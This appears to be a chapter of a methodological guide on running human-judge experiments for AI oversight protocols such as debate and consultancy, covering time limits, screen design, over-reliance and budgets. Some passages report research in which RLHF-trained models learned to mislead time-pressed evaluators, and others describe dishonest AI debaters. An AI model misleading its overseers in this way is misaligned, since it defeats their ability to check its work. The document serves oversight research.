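The first experiments with debate on these stories gave judges little time with the text, and debate didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, and some saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. On about half of the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

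The 90-second limit was too short for an ordinary reader to finish the longest sets of arguments and quotations, which could run to 2,500 characters, or about 420 words. Reading those would take 105 seconds and leave no time for the story. However, longer limits barely changed accuracy in a pilot with other workers. The pilot started at 60 seconds, moved to 90 for half of the questions after several people complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, and later tried 120. Extra time helped most when workers had only the story.

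The pilot makes it less likely that the arguments failed only because of the time limit. But workers can read only about a tenth of a story in 120 seconds, so the pilot doesn't establish what would happen with ten minutes. Most workers also finished early in the main study, with a median of 57 seconds when they had arguments. They earned a fixed sum per question plus a bonus for right answers, which gave them a reason to move on quickly.

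Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a pilot to choose the time limit for the experiment in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In the pilot, judges read the arguments with no time limit and could then open the story for up to five minutes. The researchers kept the better half of the 32 judges and looked at how long they took. Three quarters of the first verdicts came within 101 seconds, and three quarters of the verdicts with the story came within 195 seconds. These times add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per judgement.

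This is a good method to copy, though the number suits only those judges and that amount of text. Debate still didn't help. With a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues later found an advantage for debate on similar stories. Their judges couldn't open the story, could question the debaters, and could continue until they were satisfied. Any of these changes could explain the different result, so the extra time may not be the cause.

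### Caps that imitate a busy overseer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers often rely on feedback from anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on each comparison. In their own experiment, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Each evaluator judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

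The training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. On the text questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward designed for that task. On the programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the text questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

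But when everyone uses all the available time, time spent can't show which outputs are harder to check. The researchers also didn't vary the limits, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes came from time pressure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also report, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original study is still a useful example of how to measure evaluators' mistakes under a time limit, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does.

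Debate researchers cap words and rounds more often than minutes. Michael and colleagues limited each debater's speech to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotations. A consultant got twice as much, so that the total per round matched a debate's. A full round of quotations could reveal about 1.8% of an average story, and judges had seen only 3.5% of it by the end of an average debate. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced their score.

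Some judges stopped too soon. In debate, 25% of wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The corresponding rates in consultancy were 8% and 4%.

The researchers propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after a change of sides. Another option is to increase the reward for a correct verdict. A compulsory round is easy to program, but its benefit is limited. About 24 of the 154 debates ended in a wrong verdict, so the two problems affected roughly eight debates. Correcting all eight would raise accuracy from 84% to about 90%. Some judges could also switch from a right answer to a wrong one during the extra round, and an analysis of wrong verdicts can't show how often that would happen. It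 would be best to require the round for a random half of judges, without deducting points for it.

Rahman and colleagues gave every debate and consultancy exactly three rounds, with no early stopping. A fixed length makes sessions predictable and gives every judge a chance to ask questions, but it wastes time when one round is enough and may cut off a judge who needs a fourth.

### Minimum viewing times

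Liu and colleagues set a minimum reading time rather than a maximum. Their judges opened the six speeches of a debate one at a time. Opening a speech started a countdown, calculated from the speech's length at 600 words a minute. The judge could mark the speech as read and open the next one only after the countdown ended. Earlier speeches stayed available. The countdowns added up to about 61 seconds for the shortest debate and 83 seconds for the longest.

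Most people read much more slowly than 600 words a minute, so a minimum reading time based on that rate rarely delays an honest reader. It does stop people from clicking straight through to the verdict. The researchers also used it to spot skimmers, because someone who marks every speech as read the moment the countdown ends probably hasn't read them. A minimum time doesn't ensure careful reading on its own, since 29 people who had sat through the countdowns still exceeded the study's limit of 400 words a minute.

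A minimum time based on word count is better than a fixed one. A fixed minimum of 60 seconds would keep a judge waiting after finishing a 150-word argument, but would still let a judge skim a 900-word debate. The two conditions would then differ in how bored the judges get as well as in how much help they receive.

### How long judges take

| Study | Time rule | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
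| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | 90-second limit | Median 57 seconds with arguments |
| Wen and colleagues, text questions | 3-minute limit | The full 3 minutes |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10-minute limit | About 9 minutes on average |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | At least 2 minutes on average | Median about 7 minutes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds | About 11 minutes on average |
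| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Aim for 20 minutes of research | About 20 minutes |

The first study by Recchia and colleagues had a median time of seven minutes, and the study by Rahman and colleagues had an average of eleven. The gap is smaller than it looks because a few very slow sessions can pull up an average. Rahman's judges also had to complete three rounds, while Recchia's could stop talking to the AI whenever they liked.

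Recchia and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes of online research in their second study, partly because they suspected that seven minutes was too short. In the study's second wave, they told judges they could take longer, but few did. Judges also grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers as they researched, so extra time doesn't always help. The researchers call for experiments on whether more time raises or lowers accuracy when a judge starts out wrong.

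Sessions include more than the time spent judging. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent seven minutes on each judgement, but the tutorial and the reasoning tests at the end raised the total to about 16 minutes per judgement. With eight questions, the total time per judgement would fall to about 12 minutes, but the session would last more than an hour and a half.

Longer studies are easier to manage in several sittings. Rahman's judges completed an average of 8.8 debates, or more than an hour and a half of judging, after an average of 6.6 consultancies. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, each person did about 16 hours of research in all.

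### How a limit can decide which protocol wins

The five-minute limit in the study by Bowman and colleagues shows how much a time limit can affect results. When four unassisted workers voted on each story question, the group was right 50.0% of the time. With the model's help, it was right 86.0% of the time. But the published estimate for people with no time limit is 93.5%. If the workers had been free to read the whole story, AI help might have looked useless or even harmful. The measured gain therefore applies only to overseers who can't read the whole text.

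A limit can also favour one protocol over another. A tight time limit may hurt debate more than consultancy, because the judge usually has more to read and compare in a debate than in a single adviser's argument. A cap on rounds could do the opposite. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0, so a three-round cap would have cut short more of the consultancies. With AI debaters and consultants, the averages were 3.8 and 4.2, so the cap would have affected both.

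The software's timing and scoring rules can also bias the comparison. If the AI takes 30 to 60 seconds to write each new round, as in Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, three rounds could use up most of a three-minute limit, so the clock should stop while the AI writes. When time ran out, Parrish and colleagues gave workers another 30 seconds to choose, then marked a blank answer as wrong. Under that rule, a protocol that slows people down will appear to make them less accurate.

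### Reporting several time budgets

Researchers can avoid relying on one arbitrary limit by randomly assigning judgements to several, such as two, five and fifteen minutes, under each protocol. They can then add the time budget to the mixed-effects model:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂ log(T) + β₃D log(T) + uⱼ + w_q

Here T is the time budget in minutes, and D, uⱼ and w_q mean the same as before. β₂ is how much consultancy gains from extra time, and β₃ is how much more debate gains than consultancy does. If β₁ is negative and β₃ is positive, debate does worse than consultancy under short limits and better under long ones. The two protocols perform equally well when T = e^(−β₁/β₃).

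Suppose β₀ is 0.7, β₁ is −0.6, β₂ is 0.15 and β₃ is 0.5. A typical judge would then have these accuracies:

| Time budget | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 69% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 72% | 76% |
| 15 minutes | 75% | 87% |

The lines cross at about 3.3 minutes. A team that ran only the two-minute version would correctly conclude that consultancy is better at that limit, and a team that ran only the fifteen-minute version would be just as correct in concluding the reverse.

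Three time limits and two protocols make six groups, or about 1,560 judgements at 260 per group. Even that many would give only a rough estimate of β₃. A team with less money can run its main comparison at the time limit closest to what real overseers will have, with smaller groups at a shorter and a longer limit.

It's cheaper to ask each judge for a provisional answer at set times during one long judgement, but someone who expects fifteen minutes will read differently from someone who expects two. In debates where the judge decides when to stop, researchers can instead plot accuracy by round, using the probabilities judges enter as they go. They should carry each judge's final answer forward into the rounds after that judge stops. Otherwise, the later rounds would contain only the questions that judges found hard, and accuracy might seem to fall as debates went on.

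Whatever the design, readers need to know when the clock started, whether it ran while the AI was writing, and what happened when time ran out. For each condition, they also need the median and quartiles of the time spent and the share of judgements that reached the limit. If 60% of debate judgements and 10% of consultancy judgements reached the limit, it probably affected the comparison.

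## Designing the screen participants use

How judges use their time depends partly on what researchers put on the screen. The same AI output can help or mislead people, depending on which parts of it they see and whether they have already formed a view. In the clearest test of this, Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of one fact-checking screen. Accuracy on the sentences the AI was least sure about ranged from 65% to 73% across versions.

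### The parts of the screen

**Chat.** The simplest oversight screen is a chat window. Bowman and colleagues treat plain conversation as an oversight method of its own, in which people check whether a model's answers are consistent and compare several replies to the same question. The chat screen in the first study by Recchia and colleagues had buttons for doing this. One sent the original question to the model, one regenerated its last reply, and one reset the conversation so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers and simply repeat them.

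These buttons seem to have helped. In 40 of the 72 conversations where judges overcame a wrong first guess by the model, the judge caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. But the model was an early version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

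**Quotations.** Judges who can't see a story need to know which quotations from it are real. The software used by Khan and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters from each quotation and looked for an exact match in the story. Matching quotations appeared in green and all others in yellow. Michael and colleagues used yellow for the genuine ones, so a team that hires judges from an earlier project should check what the colours meant there. A match proves only that the words are in the story, and a debater can still reverse their meaning by starting a quotation just after the word "not".

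Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations only with model judges. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, and it fell when they had to argue without quotations. The model judges also treated unverified and verified quotations as equally credible until the prompt explained the difference. People may need the same help, so it's worth explaining the colours on the judging screen itself.

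Michael and colleagues also listed all the quotations beside the debate, in the order they appear in the story. The answer in the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans depended on the sequence of events, and such a list would put the arms sale above the invoice in the stolen car. The list also makes repetition easy to notice. In debates between AIs, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Neither team tested the screen with and without these features, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

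**Clues to who is lying.** Michael and colleagues removed one clue by hiding how long each debater took to write, but AI debaters can give other clues. Khan and colleagues had another model criticize each draft, and the dishonest debater was more likely to mention the critique in its final argument. They therefore rejected any argument containing the word "critique". An AI may also need several attempts if it refuses or exceeds the word limit. The delay could be a clue, so the software should finish both speeches before showing either.

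Judges in the coding-debate pilots hardly used their web access. So researchers who want judges to search probably have to explicitly ask them to, for example by requiring a link to the most useful page.

**Confidence.** Khan and colleagues let judges state a probability from 5% to 95% in steps of five points, excluding 50%. Recchia and colleagues used a slider in their second study. Jain and colleagues offered four labels, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", and left the confidence ratings out of their analysis. You can't tell from labels like these whether someone is well calibrated, because "mostly confident" doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

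If judges cannot answer 50%, they have to choose a side, so every verdict is either right or wrong. Researchers who allow 50% have to decide how to score it. Recchia and colleagues counted it as wrong in their first study and as half right in their second. If a tenth of all answers were 50%, accuracy would be five percentage points lower under the first rule than under the second.

If a confidence slider starts at 50%, researchers can't tell a judge who means 50% from one who never touched it. Hiding the handle until the judge clicks on the scale avoids this. Capping the scale at 95% makes a judge who is rightly 99% sure look underconfident.

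### What help to show

The AI fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, explains whether each claim in a sentence is accurate, and gives a verdict. It makes 50 attempts, and its confidence is the share of usable attempts that ended in the same verdict. The researchers could show or hide each part without changing the AI. They compared no help, eight combinations of these parts, and a "debate" made of two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Each participant saw only one version, with an average of 72 people per version.

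The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Entries marked "about" are estimates calculated from the published regression results.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | about 72% | about 64% | 68.7% |
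| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Two opposing outputs (debate) | about 69% | about 58% | 64.9% |

People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than a coin flip and about 18 points worse than people with no help. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so this display would seem to have little effect if judged only by overall accuracy. Search results with selected quotations were the only help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Perhaps this is because people could check the quotations instead of simply agreeing with a verdict.

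The no-help group is essential for measuring over-reliance. Its participants misjudged 38.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, even though they never saw the AI's verdict, because those sentences were also hard for people. Jain and colleagues therefore counted as over-reliance only the drop in accuracy below the no-help group's level.

Warnings didn't prevent over-reliance. The screen told people that the AI's output could be misleading and labelled each verdict "could be incorrect", and the tutorial said that the AI made mistakes. In a follow-up, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than people who were offered the same bonus but had no AI help.

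The evidence that reasoning and verdicts cause over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence that quotations help is weaker. Their overall advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons, and Holm's method would raise it to about 0.21. The paper also reports significant over-reliance for a verdict shown with confidence but not for a verdict shown alone. This contrast may not mean much, because the coefficient for a verdict with confidence was −0.356 and the worst of the non-significant displays had −0.343.

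The advantage of quotations also disappeared in a later wave, when the people in the pool had more practice. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, and quotations made no significant difference. The display that showed everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A researcher who picks a display in a pilot with beginners should therefore test it again on trained judges.

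The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same on other sentences, the fuller display would give higher accuracy overall when the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

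The AI in this experiment was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and current models are right far more often. Screens that encourage people to agree with the AI will therefore tend to produce higher overall accuracy. But oversight is meant to catch the remaining mistakes, so researchers should choose a screen mainly by how accurate people are when the AI is wrong.

The debate version was the only one where people scored lower overall than people with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. It was a weak test of debate, because the AI wasn't trained to argue for both sides and people had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version. They did about as well as people with no help whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored it.

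Earlier research found that explanations can backfire. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues and a 2023 fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, which found that showing explanations for both sides reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. They also cite a 2024 disinformation study by Schmitt and colleagues, in which written explanations helped non-experts but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. A 2025 study by He and colleagues broke the AI's work into visible steps, which reduced blind trust but could make people too sceptical.

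### When to show it

Jain and colleagues put the AI's help in a blue box above the sentence, and they didn't ask participants for their own answer first in any version. The layout may have contributed to the over-reliance. The researchers cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before seeing it. One explanation is that people accept an AI's answer because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, and those who have already worked out an answer have done some of that work.

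A first guess can't help much when the judge has nothing to base it on. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues asked judges for a guess before the chat, and most guessed nearly at random. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% before the chat to 81% after it.

Showing the case for both answers slowed the shift toward the AI's answer. Judges who read the AI's arguments for each side before the chat multiplied their odds on its answer by about three, compared with about five for judges who didn't. But the final probabilities of those who read the arguments were less well calibrated, because trusting an AI that is right 75% of the time is a fairly good strategy.

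In their second study, the freelancers saw the AI's answer and then checked it through online research. They gave a probability before seeing the answer, another after reading it (half of them also read the list of AI-written research questions), and a third after their research. With three probabilities, the researchers could separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the online research.

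Among people without the list, the odds they gave to the correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.5 when they read the AI's answer and by another factor of 2.2 during the research. But both groups also became more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, even in the second wave, which had a bonus for correct answers. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them somewhat to tell the two apart.

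Recchia and colleagues think that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not it bore on the answer. This could easily have happened on a question that asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. Both options began with the same four words, and one suggestion on the list was to check whether those words mean "At the funeral, I". Anyone who did so would find that the AI was right about them but learn nothing about which option to choose.

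The list didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. People who had it moved towards the AI's wrong answers as much as people who didn't, and moved less towards its right answers.

The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the study can't rule out other explanations. Both randomized groups saw the AI's answer before they did any research, so people may have reached the wrong answer simply because the questions were hard. The results of the ten people who researched the questions without AI hint that the AI's answer did matter. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer, and two scored lower than 98% of those 106. Perhaps seeing the answer helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

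Researchers could test directly for confirmation bias by changing only the order of the screens. Half of the judges would see the AI's answer before doing their research, as in this study. The other half would do their research and record a verdict first, then see the AI's answer and have a chance to change their minds. If confirmation bias is causing judges' confidence in the AI's mistakes, the second group should be less confident in them.

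Until someone runs that test, the order should depend on the kind of overseer the study is meant to represent. If those overseers will know what the AI has claimed before they start, the study should show the AI's answer first. If they could work without seeing the answer, it makes sense to hide it until participants have recorded a view, because hiding it has little downside.

### Whether judges may ask questions

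Khan and colleagues tested the same trained judges on interactive debates and on debates they only read as finished transcripts, and found identical accuracy.

The result surprised the researchers because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. One reason may be that a judge who hasn't read the story can't ask for a passage they don't know exists, so questions do little to fix an honest debater's poor choice of quotations. In 5% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater didn't answer the judge's question. Judges also had only two chances to speak in the three rounds.

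The "identical" accuracy with fixed and interactive debates doesn't rule out a modest difference. The 953 test judgements were divided about equally among four protocols, so each kind of debate had about 240. With accuracy near 88%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about six percentage points in either direction, and accounting for clustering would widen it. Model judges did slightly worse with interactive debates.

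Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions because pilot debates without questions had gone badly, but they didn't compare the two formats in their main study. Their screen also showed debaters the judge's current probabilities, so both sides knew how much persuading they still had to do. A fixed transcript can't adapt to the judge this way. Adapting could help the honest debater fill a gap, but it could just as easily help a dishonest one decide when to change the subject.

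For most comparisons of debate, fixed transcripts are the better default. Judges don't have to wait for the AI to write each round, and researchers can check every transcript for refusals beforehand. Several judges can also read the same transcript, which helps researchers tell a careless judge from a weak debate. Khan and colleagues lost this last advantage because they generated a new transcript for every judgement.

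Interaction makes more sense when questioning the AI is the method under test, as in the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between interactive consultancy and a fixed version in which a language model asked the questions and a person read the result, even though consultancy has no opponent to expose a lie. People who don't know what to ask may benefit little from being able to ask questions.

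### Signs that the screen is confusing people

A judge can understand the debate and still click the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues required a written explanation with every verdict, which let them find judges who had argued for one answer and chosen the other. These misclicks contributed to 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 3% in consultancies. Recchia and colleagues found four apparent misclicks among the 72 conversations in which the judge was right although the model had been wrong.

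Both counts are incomplete. A slip can make a right verdict wrong or a wrong verdict right, but Khan and colleagues looked only at wrong verdicts, and Recchia and colleagues only at some of the right ones. To estimate the true rate of slips, researchers should read the explanations for a random sample of all verdicts. It's best to hide each verdict and guess it from the explanation, since a reader who knows the verdict may interpret a vague explanation to fit.

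If a share s of judges choose the opposite of what they mean, the measured gap between two conditions shrinks to

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2s)

If judges accidentally choose the opposite of the answer they intended in 5% of judgements, a true gap of ten points between conditions becomes nine. That is a small loss, but clustering and exclusions already make gaps hard to detect. The problem is worse if one condition has a more confusing screen. If judges' intended answers are right 84% of the time in both conditions, but they slip in 5% of judgements in only one, the study will show a difference of 3.4 points that has nothing to do with oversight.

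Clear labels should prevent most slips. Each button can show the full answer instead of the letter A or B. After the judge chooses, a second screen can repeat the choice as a sentence, such as "You think it is 80% likely that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat", and ask the judge to confirm it. This screen has to appear in every condition because it also gives judges a chance to reconsider.

Some confusion comes from the material. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had misread the question in 17% of debates that ended in a wrong verdict, compared with 4% of such consultancies. There were about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind, so the difference is roughly four misreadings against one. Khan and colleagues labelled 9% of debates with wrong verdicts as hard to follow even for attentive judges, compared with 1% of such consultancies.

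Percentages like these can mislead, because they are shares of the mistakes and some conditions produce more mistakes than others. In the study by Khan and colleagues, inattentive judges contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all consultancies, which is hardly a difference. As shares of the wrong verdicts, the figures are 25% for debates and 11% for consultancies, which would suggest that debates are much harder to read. That gap is largely because judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

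Judges can also report problems directly. Michael and colleagues had everyone fill in a short survey after each debate. Jain and colleagues added an optional comment box and asked people to rate how helpful the AI's output was. Researchers should read these answers during the pilot, while they can still change the screen. Other signs of problems are sliders that nobody has moved, and very long times on the first question followed by normal times on the second.

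If researchers discover slips after the main study has begun, they should leave the verdicts as recorded, even when a judge's explanation clearly points to the other answer, and report how many slips they found. Researchers usually look for slips among the wrong verdicts, and correcting only those would raise accuracy even if judges had slipped equally often in both directions.

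## Cost per judgement and the budget

The hourly rate is only part of what a judgement costs. Researchers also pay the recruitment platform, lose some judgements to exclusions, and pay people for practice that produces no data. The full cost of one usable judgement is

c = (wt + b)(1 + f) ÷ u + T ÷ N

Here w is the hourly wage, t is the paid time per judgement in hours, b is the average bonus, f is the platform's fee as a fraction of what participants receive, and u is the share of judgements that remain after the exclusion rules are applied. T is the total cost of separate training and screening, including fees, and N is the number of usable judgements. T ÷ N falls as each trained judge makes more judgements.

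The formula uses the average bonus, but the budget has to cover the maximum bonus for every eligible participant. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, nobody earned the £6 bonus, but the researchers still needed £1,152 in reserve for the 192 people eligible.

### What published studies paid

Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16 for four judgements in that study, or £4.54 per judgement before the platform's fee. Participants spent a median of 29 minutes judging, 18 minutes on the tutorial and 18 on reasoning tests at the end, so only about £2 of the £4.54 paid for judging. The reasoning tests cost about £5 per person, or nearly £1,000 in all, and the researchers learned little from them. Numeracy was only weakly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.25) and didn't predict any of the main outcomes in the full statistical models.

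Asking each person more questions spreads the fixed 36 minutes more thinly, but clustering makes each extra judgement worth less. If s is the fixed time per session, q is the time per question and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the cheapest number of questions per person is

m = √[(s ÷ q) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

With s = 36 minutes, q = 7.25 minutes and ρ = 0.05, m is about 10. The table uses the same hourly pay of about £16.80.

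| Questions per person | Session length | Cost per judgement | Cost per independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 minutes | £12.08 | £12.08 |
| 4 | 65 minutes | £4.54 | £5.22 |
| 8 | 94 minutes | £3.28 | £4.43 |
| 10 | 109 minutes | £3.03 | £4.40 |
| 20 | 181 minutes | £2.53 | £4.93 |

Asking each person eight questions costs almost the same per independent judgement as asking ten, and leaves less time for people to get tired. Four was a reasonable choice, but eight would have given the same information for about 15% less money.

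Liu and colleagues paid 400 participants $4.50 each, a total of $1,800, plus at most $200 in 50-cent bonuses. If the platform charged a fee of one third on top of this, the study cost between $2,400 and $2,667, or $6.50 to $7.23 for each of the 369 usable judgements. The one-third rate is based on Rahman and colleagues, who paid Prolific $493.33 on top of $1,480 for participants.

The $1,973.33 paid for the screening survey of 650 people, not for any judging. Divided by the study's 896 usable sessions, it comes to $2.20 per session, which is the T ÷ N term of the formula. The cost of judging is added to that. If judges earned $16 an hour, the rate the researchers aimed for in the survey, each 11-minute session cost another $3.91 including the fee. The total would be about $6.10 per usable session, not counting the sessions that the researchers paid for and discarded.

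When a study needs a rare kind of judge, the cost of screening is a strong reason to ask each judge many questions. Rahman and colleagues spent about $29 on screening for every judge they kept, but each judge completed about 13 usable sessions, so screening cost about $2 per session. With one session per judge, screening would have cost several times as much as judging.

Exclusions also raise the cost of each usable judgement. At Carro and colleagues' exclusion rate, researchers pay for 1.36 judgements to get one they can use, compared with 1.08 at Liu and colleagues' rate.

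Development is the largest hidden cost. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, but only 953 (15%) were from the final test. The others came from training, screening, seven rounds of refinement and further experiments. Their judges worked over a thousand hours at $35 an hour, so wages alone exceeded $35,000, or about $37 per final-test judgement. A team that budgets only for its main experiment will probably run out of money before that experiment starts.

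Long judgements are expensive even without much development. If 100 people each researched 50 questions for 20 minutes per question at $35 an hour, wages alone would come to about $58,000.

### Two budgets for the same comparison

The running example compares debate (84% accuracy) with consultancy (74%) and needs 260 independent judgements per condition. A team could buy these judgements from a crowd or from a vetted panel.

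The crowd budget assumes that each person gives one judgement on the terms Liu and colleagues offered, that 92% of judgements are usable, and that the platform charges a fee of one third of pay and bonuses. Getting 520 usable judgements takes 564 people. About 79% of them earn the bonus, so the bonus averages just under 40 cents per person.

The panel budget assumes that the team keeps 21 of the 30 people who practise on 24 questions, which double as the screening test. Everyone earns $35 an hour, including during practice. The budget allows 11 minutes per question, the average in Rahman and colleagues' study. Khan and colleagues' judges worked at a similar pace, averaging at least nine minutes if their thousand hours covered all 6,476 judgements. With a ρ of 0.03, the panel needs about 400 judgements per condition, and the budget assumes that all of them are usable.

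| | Crowd | Vetted panel |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 564 | 30, of whom 21 stay |
| Usable judgements | 520 | 800 |
| Pay for judging | $2,761 | $5,133 |
| Training and screening | Included in the session | $4,620 |
| Platform fee | $920 | Any agency fee is extra |
| Total | About $3,700 | About $9,800 |
| Per usable judgement | $7 | $12 |
| Per independent judgement | $7 | $19 |

The panel could cost less or more than budgeted. The estimate of 800 judgements is cautious because it ignores the benefit of having the same people judge both conditions. If a judge's skill in one condition partly carries over to the other, about 620 judgements would be enough, and the total would fall to about $8,600. But Khan and colleagues trained their judges for longer than this budget allows. Copying their separate screening questions and calibration practice would raise the total to about $15,500, or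 $19 per judgement.

Both budgets leave out an unassisted baseline, which would add about $700 for a hundred crowd judgements. A hundred may be enough because the gap between debate and no help is usually larger than the gap between debate and consultancy. The budgets also leave out the cost of running the AI and the researchers' time, which can be large in some designs. For example, Carro and colleagues put one of their own team in every chat room where human judges discussed a debate.

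A panel costs more than a crowd, but its judges are practised, can learn a difficult task, and can return for the next experiment. A second study with the same 21 people would need no new training and would cost between $4,000 and $5,100, not much more than a study with a new crowd.

A panel also protects the study against inattention. If a fifth of the crowd's usable judgements are random guesses that passed the attention checks, the ten-point gap shrinks to eight, the study needs about 480 judgements per condition, and the cost of using the crowd rises to about $6,800. The two plans cost the same when nearly a third of the crowd's judgements are guesses, assuming that nobody on the panel guesses.

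Crowds suit tasks that people can learn in a few minutes, because longer training can reverse the comparison. If the task takes an hour to learn, the crowd plan requires paying for that hour 564 times, at $18 an hour plus the fee. Each usable judgement would then cost about $33, and the whole study about $17,000.

The crowd's advantage is much larger for small effects. Detecting a five-point gap, between 84% and 79%, takes about 950 independent judgements per condition, which would cost about $13,500 from the crowd. A panel of 21 would need about 5,700 judgements, even with the precision gained by having each member judge both conditions, and judging wages alone would be about $37,000. Without that gain, the panel could not detect the gap with any number of judgements.

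### What experts cost

Experts earn more per hour and often take longer over each judgement. Reviewers in the study of AI research ideas by Si and colleagues averaged 52 minutes per review, almost five times the panel's 11 minutes. Rates vary widely between fields and countries, and recruiting companies add a margin. The hourly rates below are round numbers for planning, and researchers should replace them with a quote.

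| Assumed hourly rate | 11 minutes per judgement | 52 minutes per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $9 | $43 |
| $100 | $18 | $87 |
| $200 | $37 | $173 |

At $100 an hour and 52 minutes per judgement, 800 judgements would cost about $69,000 in wages. Few teams can afford to use experts as judges in a full comparison of two protocols, unless the study is about expert overseers.

Experts are better value as a check on the answer key. One expert who spends 20 minutes on each of 52 questions would cost about $1,700 at the same rate. A second expert could then look only at the questions where the first disagreed with the official answer. Having experts check only the questions that most judges got wrong would save money, but it would bias the results. Corrections would nearly always turn wrong verdicts into right ones, while errors in the key that had made judges look right would stay.

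### Buying several verdicts on each question

A team can also pay for several judges per question and combine their verdicts. In their final test, Khan and colleagues had between four and eight judgements for each question under each protocol. They tried taking the most confident verdict, a majority vote, and a vote weighted by confidence. All three methods improved accuracy in every protocol, and the weighted votes did best, raising debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The test had only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions.

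The gain is about what independent votes would produce. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 88% of the time and their votes are independent, a majority of three is right 96% of the time and a majority of five nearly 99%. Votes on the same question are rarely independent, because a misleading argument tends to mislead everyone who reads it. But Khan and colleagues generated a new debate for every judgement, so a weak argument by the honest debater affected only one vote. They couldn't tell whether pooling votes worked by cancelling the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Cancelling the debaters' mistakes probably accounts for much of the gain, since the honest debater's poor choices of quotation contributed to most of the wrong verdicts in debates. If so, a team that shows five judges the same transcript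 will gain less.

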